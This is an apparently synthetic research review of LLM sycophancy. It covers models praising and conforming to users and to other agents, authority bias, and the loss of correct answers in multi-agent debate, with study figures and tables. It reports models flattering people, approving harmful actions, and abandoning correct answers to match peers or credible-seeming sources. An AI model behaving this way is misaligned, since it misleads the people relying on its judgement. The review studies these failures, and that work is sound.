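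One agent that mirrors little is enough to keep a pair's praise low. If both agents have b = 1, but one has g = 0.9 and the other g = 0.1, their praise settles at about 2.1 and 1.2, compared with 10 each when both have g = 0.9. This might be a reason to pair different models, if the second one mirrors less.

The model leaves out a lot, including how real agents respond to what the proposal says and the limit on how strong a compliment can get. It allows praise that starts low to rise or level off but never fall, so it can't reproduce the quiet endings that Collier asked about. The model is useful mainly for separating two explanations that are easy to confuse. Training that makes an agent warmer towards everyone raises b, while g represents imitation of the transcript.

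Real models seem to mirror praise, to different degrees. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. A model judge scored every turn for flattery, defined as praise of the partner or of the conversation. To measure a partner's effect on a model, they took the model's average flattery with that partner and subtracted its average with its own copy. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 raised their partners' flattery the most, and models that flattered their own copies more tended to have this effect on others.

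Some models were also much easier to influence than others. Ko and Geiping represented the content and style of each final message as a list of numbers, then measured how far each model had shifted towards its partner. A score of 0 means the model ended up where it does when talking to a copy of itself, and 1 means it ended up where its partner does when talking to its own copy. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. These figures cover the whole message, not just its praise, so they aren't values of g.

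The flattery scores don't give a value for g either. They are averages over entire debates, so they show that a partner affects how much an agent flatters, but not that praise climbs from one turn to the next. The agents were also arguing about public policy, not developing a plan. When Ko and Geiping gave copies of a model no side to defend, the copies' stated opinions settled at a level typical of that model instead of growing steadily more extreme. One would expect this in the toy model with g below 1.

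Bhattacharjee and colleagues found some indirect evidence that the tone of earlier text matters. They gave 14 models a long, pre-written conversation and then a message from a user. Personal conversations raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from a different user. A technical conversation of the same length lowered it by about 1.5 points. So length alone can't explain the increase, but the personal and technical conversations differed in subject as well as tone.

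### The preference for adding

Praise may have little to do with why the plans grow. People also tend to add rather than remove. In 2021 Adams and colleagues gave participants tasks such as stabilising a Lego structure, making a pattern symmetrical and editing text. *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* (Fischer, Winter and colleagues, 2021) summarises the findings as a strong preference for adding elements over removing them. According to *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, a later comparison of people with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, participants often added even when removing something was the better solution. The tendency varies in strength. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) only partly confirmed the original results, and found that children aged nine and ten overlooked removal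 more than adults did.

In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) gave similar tasks to language models. One was to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing a single letter. Adding an "a" to make "abba" and removing the "a" to make "bb" both work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added the letter every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 99.5% of its correct answers. The researchers used both "add or remove" and "remove or add" in the instructions, so the word order can't explain this.

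The results varied more when the models had to make a tower of four bricks and a tower of five the same height. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always added a brick and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 76% of valid answers, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one 98% of the time, so the preference for adding depends on the model and the task. These models are also two years old, and choosing "abba" over "bb" isn't a mistake. The experiment on editing is closer to brainstorming. When asked to improve a summary, its own or another writer's, Mistral 7B made it longer in 59% to 75% of cases.

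Santagata and De Nobili suggest that models inherited the habit of adding from human writing. They cite research showing that words like "add" and "more" are more common in English than "subtract" and "less". They also note that Adams and colleagues found that people preferred adding more strongly when asked to improve a design than when asked to make it worse. Agents in a brainstorm are nearly always trying to improve something, so they may show the stronger preference.

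The models in these experiments answered each request independently, with no partner or earlier conversation, and still added to the plans. So praise isn't necessary for additions, which fits the case of Andy Hall's constitution. Developers might reinforce the habit if they choose between plans using a model judge that rates longer ones higher.

None of these studies shows that praise causes added complexity. In the AI Village's Global Data Mosaic the two occurred together, but a single cause, such as training agents to be helpful, could produce both the compliments and the time capsules. Praise could still contribute by replacing criticism, since an agent that calls every part brilliant has no reason to remove any. An experimenter could test this by giving agents the same half-finished plan with a compliment, a neutral acknowledgement or an objection, then counting what they add and remove.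 If the compliment led to no more additions and no fewer removals than the neutral message, praise wouldn't be causing the growth.

### What extra components cost

A second toy calculation shows how much larger a plan can grow when criticism is missing, whatever the reason for its absence. A plan starts with one component, and the agents add one per turn for ten turns. Each turn, criticism has some chance of removing a component. If that chance is 0.1, criticism removes one component on average and ten remain. If the chance is 0.8, criticism removes eight on average and three remain.

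Suppose that every component must work for the plan to succeed, and that each works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The ten-part plan then has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of success, compared with 0.9³, or about 73%, for the three-part plan. Each added component lowers the chance of success by only a tenth of what it was, so no single addition looks reckless.

The calculated chance of success is low mainly because the calculation assumes that every component must work. In the library example, though, the homework club could survive if the gold tier for sponsors failed. Some additions also make a plan safer. If a component that works 90% of the time gets an equally reliable and independent backup, at least one of the two will work 99% of the time. A larger plan may also achieve more when it succeeds. The calculation applies best to plans whose parts depend on each other, such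 as a prize scheme that needs the app, the points and the sponsors.

It also treats all components as equally risky, when the worst problem may be in the original idea. Suppose the club works only half the time because many teenagers are busy on Saturdays, and every other part still works 90% of the time. The ten-part plan then succeeds about 19% of the time, and cutting it to three parts raises its success rate to only about 41%. If an agent asks about Saturdays and the club moves to a day when it works 90% of the time, the three-part plan's success rate goes back up to 73%.

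## Do models flatter other models as they flatter people?

Models probably do flatter other models as they flatter people, at least when flattery means giving in on a question of fact. When researchers attribute the same claim to different sources, models accept it from other AIs about as readily as from people, and sometimes slightly more so. It's an open question whether they also praise other models as much as they praise people.

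### How much models approve of people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models approved of things people had done. They used 3,027 requests for general advice, 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that the poster was wrong in every one of these posts. A model classified each reply by whether it explicitly approved of the person's action.

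The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives the figures from the final version, which *Science* published in March 2026. On average, the models approved 49% more often than humans. They sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and approved of 47% of the harmful actions. In one case, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top Reddit reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

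The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points. On the general advice questions, the preprint gives a human approval rate of 39% and presents the models' results as differences from that rate, with an average of 47. If those differences are in percentage points, the models approved about 86% of the time.

The human baseline is also rather strict. It comes from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, who don't have to face the person they are criticizing and presumably approve less often than friends would. On the Reddit posts, the human approval rate is 0% by design, because the researchers chose only cases where the community had condemned the poster.

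*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) has a more natural baseline, because participants discussed a donation in a live chat with either a model or another person. The models were still more sycophantic than the human advisers, according to both the participants and an analysis of the chats. But when advisers suggested an amount, the models' average (£36.70) was close to the humans' (£35.90), and participants' final donations didn't differ between the two groups. The comparison is imperfect, because only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human.

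Cheng and colleagues also tested how approval affects people, in experiments with 2,405 participants. After talking to a sycophantic model about a real conflict, participants felt 25% more in the right than those who had talked to a less agreeable one. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated the sycophantic model's answers as better. Telling participants whether a reply came from a human or an AI didn't change its influence.

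All of these studies compare models with human advisers. None compares how a model treats a human partner with how it treats a model partner. In the library example, if a librarian had proposed the homework club, the studies suggest that B would be kinder to the librarian than a human adviser would, but they don't show whether B would be kinder to the librarian than to A.

### How the message reaches the model

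Chat models read a conversation as messages in different slots, usually one each for the developer's instructions, the user, the model's own replies and the results of tools such as web search. Developers train models to be helpful to whoever is in the user slot. If a model has learned to please the user in particular, it may treat another agent as a user when that agent's message arrives in the user slot.

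Systems differ in where they put these messages. Microsoft's group chat sends other agents' messages as user messages, so B would read A's proposal in the same slot as a librarian's. Other systems copy the agents' answers into a single prompt and label each one with its author. A developer can also let one agent call another as a tool, and the reply then comes back in the slot used for search results.

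Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, offer some evidence that the way a competing answer is presented affects whether a model adopts it. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with the reasoning of a different model that disagreed. The challenge came either as a follow-up message from a user or in a side-by-side comparison, where the model had to pick the more accurate of the two answers. On average, the models adopted the challenger's answer 56.1% of the time after the follow-up and 43.6% of the time in the side-by-side comparison.

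The gap was especially large for Llama 3.3 70B, which changed a correct first answer 80.3% of the time after a follow-up but 43.4% of the time in a comparison. Only GPT-4o mini changed its first answer more often in the comparison.

This resembles what happens when a framework delivers one agent's message to another as a user message, since a model had written the reasoning. However, the two conditions differed in order as well as speaker. In the follow-up, the model had already given an answer, and the challenge came last. The experiment can't show how much of the gap is due to the message coming from the user and how much to the order.

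Tone made a bigger difference than format. When the challenger asserted that the answer should be C, for example, and gave no reasons, the models switched 84.5% of the time. When a more formal message asked them to assess the same bare answer, they switched 24.1% of the time. An agent that states its views flatly may therefore get more agreement than one that carefully explains them, whichever slot its message arrives in.

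Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested more directly whether it matters if a message comes from a tool or from the user. They gave models a wrong answer as the output of a tool the model had called, as a user's report of what the tool had returned, or as the user's own belief. The tool output was very persuasive, but for most models the user's report of it worked nearly as well. This suggests that the evidence a message appears to offer matters more than whether it arrives as tool output or as a user message.

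### The same claim from different sources

The tool test was part of a larger experiment on four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. Shapira and colleagues took questions that the models answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer. They attributed the endorsement to the user, to someone without credentials, such as an acquaintance of the user, or to a credible source, such as a professor or a textbook.

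The models followed the user more often than the person without credentials, so users seem to have a small advantage. But they followed the credible sources far more often than the user. When a user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

Models that resisted users' suggestions also tended to resist those from other sources. In a test where half the suggestions were right and half were wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user also made models less responsive to other sources. How readily a model defers to people may therefore be a reasonable predictor of how readily it defers to other agents, at least on factual questions.

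Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found a similar ranking when they attributed the same wrong answer to either a "verified source" or a user who claimed to be an expert. The verified source led seven of eight models to reverse between 45% and 88% of their correct answers, and it influenced most models more than the user did. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and neither swayed Gemini 3.1 Pro.

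The two studies disagree somewhat about what happens inside the models. Kumar and Chopra removed the internal direction associated with deferring to a source and, separately, the one associated with deferring to a user. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 percentage points but agreement with wrong users by only 16.8. Removing the user direction cut agreement with users by 41.6 points and with sources by 10.8. This suggests that a developer could train a model not to defer to users and find that it still defers to other sources.

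Shapira and colleagues instead looked for overlap between deference to users and deference to sources. In two small models, they switched off 1,000 weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that supported giving in to users. Both models then also deferred less to credible sources, even when the sources were right. When the researchers chose weights using only examples of deference to sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. The findings are compatible if the two kinds of deference share some components but not all.

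Neither study labelled a source as another AI. Their results still matter for groups of agents because developers often give agents titles such as "market analyst" or "senior engineer". If models treat these titles as credentials, they could defer more to an agent than to an ordinary user.

### Human peers and AI peers

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) made the most direct comparison in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They showed 12 open models questions, each with seven peers giving the same wrong answer, and measured how often the models conformed. The questions ranged from line-length comparisons to logic puzzles.

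Conformity was 13.3% when the peers had no labels, 17.4% when the prompt called them AI assistants, and 11.8% when it called them human participants. Only the increase for AI peers was statistically significant. If models conformed mainly to please people, one would expect them to conform more with human peers than with AI peers.

The increase may have little to do with AI as such. The prompt described the AI participants as "like you", and the models also favoured arbitrary groups. A model assigned to Group Blue conformed to a blue majority 16.4% of the time and to a green majority 4.2% of the time. The researchers also note that models may assume unlabelled participants are human, which would explain why adding the human label changed so little.

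Group labels also affected how models responded to a peer who gave the right answer. When one member of the other group answered correctly, models became more likely to conform to a wrong majority from their own group. The conformity rate rose from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over the different kinds of groups.

Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Conformity to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7%, and the labels "AI" and "human" no longer made a significant difference.

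This may explain why an earlier study found no difference. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) asked nine models to reason step by step about medical, legal and investment cases. In the medical task, a model chose between two diagnoses. It saw one symptom that pointed to the right diagnosis two-thirds of the time, and the opinions of one to three human or AI clinicians who were equally accurate.

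The researchers then estimated how much weight the models gave each opinion. A weight of 1 means relying on an opinion exactly as much as its stated accuracy warrants, and a higher weight means relying on it too much.

| Task | Adviser's stated accuracy | Weight of a human adviser | Weight of an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 1.553 | 1.556 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.664 | 0.660 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.710 | 0.707 |

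The human and AI weights are almost identical in every task. The researchers had predicted that models would favour humans, partly because earlier work found that GPT-4 gave more money to humans than to AIs in a sharing game. A weight of 1.55 has a modest effect, equivalent to treating an adviser who is right 55% of the time as if they were right about 58% of the time.

Agents may also get more agreement because there are several of them. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) gave models the same counterargument either by itself or attributed to two other agents. On a shared set of questions, attributing it to the agents made 21 of 22 models more likely, on balance, to change their answers. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the sources being agents from the effect of there being two of them, so two people might have been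 just as persuasive.

Other work suggests that models respond to who is speaking. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) warns that small changes to the social context may shift which speaker a model follows, although models differed greatly. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), hiding which agent had written each answer reduced harmful changes of answer more than helpful ones, presumably because the agents had only the content to judge.

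### Do models favour their own work?

If models like their own writing, copies of one model might praise each other more than they would praise a person. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 political and social topics. The models then rated how much they agreed with every statement, sometimes with no author given and sometimes with a label that attributed it, correctly or not, to a person, another model or the model itself.

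Without labels, agreement averaged above 90% for every pairing of models. OpenAI's o3-mini and Mistral agreed slightly more with their own statements than with other models', but Grok 2 showed no such preference overall. Because the models agreed with nearly everything, there was little room for a preference to show.

Telling models that they had written a statement lowered agreement with it in three of the four models, even when the label was false, and slightly raised o3-mini's. The effect also varied by subject. On the origin of COVID-19, Mistral's agreement was 98.3% when it was told the statement was its own and around 95% when it was told another model had written it.

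Some human labels had much larger effects. When the statements were attributed to a person from China, the agreement of DeepSeek's model fell by about 6 points overall and by about 24 points on international relations. Its agreement with an argument for Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", with the explanation that a Chinese person should not hold that view. Simply comparing people with models can therefore be misleading, since the result may depend heavily on which person the label describes.

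### Would agents flatter each other less, or more?

Removing the human audience is unlikely to stop models from giving in to false beliefs, even though the lack of a user to please is the main reason to expect less flattery between agents. Shapira and colleagues tested a version of this idea by telling models either that the user would see their answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. A separate task confirmed that the models understood the difference, yet a user's false belief swayed them by about the same amount in both conditions.

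The absence of a user might reduce praise even if it has no effect on factual agreement, because a compliment needs a recipient and an answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that giving in on facts shares a mechanism with inflating feedback on a person's work. Anthropic's staff also found Claude Mythos Preview curt with the subagents it directed, which is some evidence against flattery between models.

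Agents may flatter each other more than they flatter people because they often share a style and a set of preferences, but the evidence for this is weak. Germani and Spitale found only slight self-preference. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, conformity to a majority labelled as the model's own family was 16.4%, not significantly above the 13.3% for unlabelled peers. Conformity was only 6.9% when the majority was labelled as GPT models, a different family from the model under test. Because the answers themselves were the same, these figures reflect the effect of family labels and can't show whether models are more impressed by writing that resembles their own.

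Mirrored warmth is a more promising reason why models might flatter each other more than they flatter people. Experiments that swap the source of a message keep its text fixed, so they deliberately exclude any effect of how the other party responds to praise. If people return compliments less readily than agents do, the toy model of the praise loop predicts that agents would end up flattering each other more than they flatter people, even if their first messages were no warmer. Ko and Geiping's debates support part of this account, since some models made their partners' messages more flattering.

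The lack of a human to interrupt the exchange may also matter. Most of the source-swapping experiments last only one or two turns, so they can't test this. *When Identity Skews Debate* reports that distortions due to identity accumulated over longer debates, but copies of Claude Opus 4 thanked each other profusely even in the short conversations they were free to end. Long exchanges may strengthen mutual praise, but they don't seem necessary for it to begin.

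### What the studies measured

No published study appears to compare a model's praise for people directly with its praise for other models. Vennemeyer and colleagues scored praise in replies to simulated users, and Ko and Geiping scored flattery between debating models, but their tasks and scales differed too much for the scores to be comparable.

To test this directly, an experimenter could give a model the same proposal either as a user message or in a labelled transcript, and attribute it either to a person or to an AI agent. Counting the compliments in the replies to all four versions would separate the effect of where the proposal appears from the effect of its stated author. The experimenter could then let the conversation continue, with either a person or an agent replying, to see whether any difference grows.

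| Study | Who addressed whom | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | People asked models or humans for advice | Approval of the person's actions | Models approved more often than humans |
| *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* | People chatted with a model or a human | Sycophancy, as judged by participants and from the chats | Models were more sycophantic |
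| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Simulated users wrote to a model | Praise | Praise rose far less than the quality of the contributions warranted |
| Ko and Geiping | Models debated each other | Flattery of the partner or the conversation | Some models raised their partners' flattery |
| Kim and Khashabi | A user challenged a model, or the model compared two answers | Changed answer | Seven of eight models gave in more to the user |
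| Shapira and colleagues | A user cited their own belief, another person, an expert, a reference or a tool | Changed answer | Credible sources had more influence than users |
| Kumar and Chopra | A verified source or a self-described expert user endorsed an answer | Changed answer | The source had more influence in most models |
| Soffer and colleagues | AI, human or unlabelled peers gave a model a wrong answer | Changed answer | 17.4% for AI, 11.8% for human and 13.3% for unlabelled peers |
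| *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* | Human or AI advisers gave a model their opinions | Weight given to each opinion | No detectable difference |
| Li and colleagues | A model read a counterargument alone or attributed to two agents | Changed answer | The two agents had more influence on 21 of 22 models |
| Germani and Spitale | A model read statements with or without an author's name | Stated agreement | Agreement fell in three of four models when the model believed it was the author |

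## Does agreement among agents push out correct objections?

Groups of agents often lose a correct answer that one of them held at the start. But discussion also fixes wrong answers, and in one set of more than 6,500 debates it fixed about three times as many answers as it spoiled. The experiments in this section measure changed answers, agreement within the group or the accuracy of the final choice, and none of them counts compliments. Their results apply to mutual praise only if agents that praise each other also give in to each other, and research on models' internal activity suggests that agents can do one without the other.

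### Why researchers use questions with known answers

In the library example, neither agent asked whether teenagers are free on Saturdays, but we can't tell whether the group missed a correct objection, because the teenagers in that town may be free. With an exam question, the experimenter knows the right answer. If one agent answers correctly before the discussion and the group settles on a different answer, the group has dropped a correct objection.

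In the usual experiment, each agent first answers alone. The agents then read one another's answers and reasoning and answer again, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds. The experimenter compares the first answers with the last.

An exam question is only a rough substitute for a proposal, which can have several faults and some merits at once. The agents in these experiments also have to commit to an answer before they talk, whereas agent B in the library example never stated a view of the homework club that it could later abandon. So the experiments can show that agents drop objections, but not that they fail to think of them.

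### How often divided groups miss the right answer

Yao and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, in groups of two or three that debated for five rounds. Some groups were copies of one model and others mixed the two. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, and MMLU Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge. In some groups the agents debated as equals, and in others a judge model read the debate and picked an answer.

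Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. Among questions on which the agents initially disagree and at least one is right, it is the share that don't end in agreement on the correct answer. Suppose two agents initially disagree on 20 questions, with one of them right each time. They end up agreeing on the correct answer to 8 questions, agreeing on a wrong answer to 9 and still disagreeing on 3. The rate is (9 + 3) / 20, or 60%, because questions on which the agents still disagree also count as collapsed.

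The table shows some of the results for groups without a judge. The single-agent figure is for the best model in the group.

| Group | Test | Single agent | Group | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llamas | CommonsenseQA | 85.01% | 83.70% | 86.36% |
| Two Qwens | CommonsenseQA | 85.50% | 83.62% | 81.71% |
| Three Qwens | CommonsenseQA | 85.50% | 85.59% | 43.36% |
| Two Qwens | MMLU Pro | 66.46% | 66.60% | 62.67% |
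| Three Qwens | MMLU Pro | 66.46% | 72.10% | 31.66% |
| Two Qwens, one Llama | MMLU Pro | 66.46% | 73.00% | 27.46% |

The highest collapse rate in the study was 86.36%, for two Llamas on CommonsenseQA, well above the 50% that a pair would score by settling every disagreement with a coin toss. The main results don't separate groups that agreed on a wrong answer from groups that were still divided at the end, so the correct objection may have survived in some of the groups counted as collapsed. In the example with 20 questions, counting only wrong agreement would lower the rate from 60% to 45%.

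It's also hard to tell whether three agents resist collapse better than two, because a divided trio may start with two correct agents who only need to persuade the third, while a pair that disagrees has at most one correct agent.

A group can have a high collapse rate but lose little accuracy, because most questions never divide it. On MMLU Pro, pairs of the same model collapsed in about 62% of the cases where they disagreed, but Yao and colleagues put the affected questions at roughly 10%, apparently of all questions asked. Pairs scored about as well as the best single agent on MMLU Pro and 1.3 to 4.5 points worse on CommonsenseQA. Trios beat the single agent on MMLU Pro by 2.3 to 6.5 points.

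To test whether sycophancy caused the collapses, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5 mini read the debates and score each agent from 0, for independent reasoning, to 100, for pure echoing. They also calculated how often each agent abandoned a correct answer while the group was divided. Across the CommonsenseQA debates, the two measures had a correlation of 0.902. Sycophancy scores tended to be lowest in the first round and to rise as the debate went on.

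Some of this correlation comes from overlap between the two measures. Under the scoring instructions, GPT-5 mini looked for agents that had changed their responses to match others without reasoning independently. An agent that switches answers is therefore likely to score higher on both.

### Making agents more or less agreeable

Yao and colleagues also changed the agents' behaviour directly, using eight sets of instructions that range from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". This gives better evidence of cause and effect. Level 1 tells an agent to put accuracy first even if that means disagreeing. Level 6 tells it to be positive and affirming so that the other agents feel valued, and level 7 tells it that its main priority is to make them feel good about their ideas. Level 8 tells it to please the others even if that makes its answers less accurate. Levels 6 and 7 are close to instructions for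 mutual praise, although the researchers measured accuracy and collapse, not compliments.

The effects on accuracy were small. Yao and colleagues tested two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA with 45 combinations of levels, and accuracy ranged from 81.98% to 83.87%. It was lowest when both agents were peacemakers, instructed to please each other. Without any such instructions the pair scored 83.62%, so the worst combination lost 1.64 percentage points and the best gained 0.25.

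The range was wider when the two models debated each other. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy varied from 78.95% to 82.06% over 81 combinations and was highest when both models were troublemakers. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, in a debate between Llama and Qwen on MMLU Pro.

In many groups the best combination paired an agreeable agent with a stubborn one. Yao and colleagues think some agreeableness helps because an agent with a wrong answer has to be willing to give it up. This is plausible, but when researchers pick the best of 45 or 81 combinations, part of its advantage may be luck. A judge's agreeableness made little difference to accuracy.

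### Discussion compared with a simple vote

Discussion may not be the reason three agents outperform one, because a vote among three independent answers can also outperform one answer. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues that found no significant difference between debating and answering independently when both used the same method of combining answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) also cites evidence that voting accounts for most of the reported gains from debate.

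Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared groups' votes before discussion with their votes after two rounds of it. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small and now old models. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, and the researchers repeated this with five random samples.

| Test | Groups that improved | Groups that got worse | Range of changes |
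|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0 | 10 | −8.0 to −0.8 points |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 3 | 7 | −12.0 to +5.6 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6 | 4 | −6.8 to +4.4 points |

The largest loss was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error. Discussion did best on school mathematics, perhaps because agents can check one another's arithmetic step by step. It never helped on commonsense questions, and judging whether a homework club will attract teenagers is probably more like those than like mathematics.

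Wynn and colleagues also found that agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. This comparison partly depends on how many agents were right to begin with. If 80 of 100 first answers are right, four times as many answers can change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues see this as a sign of social influence, but an agent that doesn't know whether its answer is right has good reason to treat being outnumbered as evidence that it is wrong. If it never changed its answer when outnumbered, it would also keep more of its wrong answers.

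One ally may be enough to keep an agent from giving up a correct answer, though the evidence conflicts. *Who Convinced Whom?* cites a study by Kumarappan and Mujoo in which a single correct dissenter sharply reduced how often agents gave in. But Soffer and colleagues found that a correct dissenter from a rival group can have the opposite effect, so the dissenter's identity may matter as much as the answer.

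Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by telling agents they would receive a payoff for each right answer and should maximise it. The agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. The researchers conclude that sycophancy alone can't explain the losses. Alternatively, the instruction may have been too weak to change the agents' behaviour. The standard prompt also includes an instruction to use the other agents' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer, which may itself encourage agents to switch.

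*Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of four models' internal activity, reports that agents which yielded to a unanimous majority still represented the premise behind their original answer. The premise would help the group only if an agent or a developer brought it back into the discussion.

### Three ways to lose a correct answer

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) distinguishes three ways a group can fail. Each team had ten copies of one small model (Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B) and worked for three rounds. The tests were GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school mathematics problems with large, unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard, which covers a selection of difficult academic subjects. The prompt warned agents that their teammates might be wrong, unlike the one Wynn and colleagues used.

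The study compared debating agents to agents that revised their answers alone. It also had a control in which each agent read its peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, which made the prompt longer without adding any views on the question. The table gives the accuracy of the team's vote after three rounds.

| Model | Test | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
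| Qwen | GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral | GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama | GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen | MMLU-Hard | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral | MMLU-Hard | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama | MMLU-Hard | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone but didn't beat it, except when the researchers made Qwen's answers more random. In that case, debate scored 61.7% on MMLU-Hard and revising alone scored 60.0%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The differences for Llama weren't significant either.

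**Conformity.** The first route is following the majority. The study measures how often an agent gives the answer that was most common among its peers in the previous round. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, this rate reached 85.5%. The researchers call this sycophancy, but the figure seems to include agents that held the majority answer all along. In the first round, before the agents had read anything from each other, an average of 87.2% of Qwen agents already agreed with the most common answer. Even when agents saw only unrelated reasoning, they matched its most common answer about a quarter of the time, the rate expected by chance with four options. A more informative comparison is that agreement was 90.1% after debate but 81.7% after agents revised alone.

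Reading other agents' work can also disrupt an agent's reasoning without drawing it towards the majority. Ministral agents that had the right answer on GSM-Hard lost it 70% of the time after reading their peers' work. But only 42.3% of agents agreed with the most common answer after debate, compared with 55.2% after revising alone, so the team hadn't united around a wrong answer.

Some apparent reasoning failures can come from the experimental set-up. In an early run on MMLU-Hard with a strict length limit, 82.2% of Ministral's final replies in debate ended before they reached an answer. Raising the limit shrank the gap between debate and revising alone from 26.3 points to 3.3. The replies on GSM-Hard didn't have this problem.

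The third way to lose a correct answer is in the final vote, when at least one agent still has it but the team picks another. On GSM-Hard, at least one Ministral agent was right on 53.0% of questions, while the team was right on only 20.7%. The researchers call this 32.3-point difference the oracle gap, because only someone who already knew the answer could pick the right agent every time.

All three models had a larger oracle gap on MMLU-Hard when the agents worked alone than when they debated, so the gap isn't good evidence that discussion does harm. Debate made the gap smaller by removing correct answers before the vote, which left fewer for the vote to discard.

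| Model (MMLU-Hard) | At least one agent right after debate | After revising alone | After unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 74.3% | 87.7% | 90.0% |
| Ministral | 81.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| Llama | 69.3% | 89.3% | 89.7% |

These numbers are the study's clearest evidence that agreement pushes out correct objections. Longer prompts can't be the cause, because adding unrelated reasoning left as many right answers as revising alone did. However, some of the lost answers were presumably lucky guesses, which are common when ten agents choose among four options. Losing them does little harm to a vote, and the teams' accuracy was only 2.7 to 6.0 points lower after debate. The loss would matter more if a person or a critic were to read the minority's reasons.

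Debate also made it harder to tell from agents' confidence which ones were right. When Qwen agents revised their answers alone on MMLU-Hard, the right ones were on average 4.2 points more confident than the wrong ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. After debate, the difference was 1.4 points.

The researchers expect larger models to conform too. In a preliminary test on GSM-Hard, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen matched the majority 95.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one. These rates don't establish that larger models conform, because a stronger model's majority is presumably right more often, and agents would then match it by being right themselves.

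### Collapses and corrections

Li and colleagues counted how often debates between three copies of one model changed the majority answer from right to wrong, and from wrong to right, on MMLU Pro. Counting only the right answers lost can make any discussion look harmful. They call it a collapse when the majority is right at first and wrong after three rounds, and a correction when the reverse happens. The results for one model, GLM-4.6, on 200 questions were as follows.

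| | Majority right at the end | Majority wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right at the start | 146 | 6 (collapses) |
| Majority wrong at the start | 5 (corrections) | 43 |

The debate changed the outcome of 11 questions, but accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5% because the corrections nearly offset the new errors.

In the full set of 6,925 debates, Li and colleagues found 253 collapses. For the 6,525 debates between open models, they calculated that keeping each group's first majority answer would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points. Skipping the discussion would be worthwhile only if losing a right answer were at least 3.2 times as bad as failing to fix a wrong one.

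How often agents lose a correct majority depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek's model lost none of its correct majorities, while one Qwen model lost almost 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B changed their answers about equally often in debate, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet only 2.2%. So how often agents change their answers is a poor indicator of whether they are giving up good ones.

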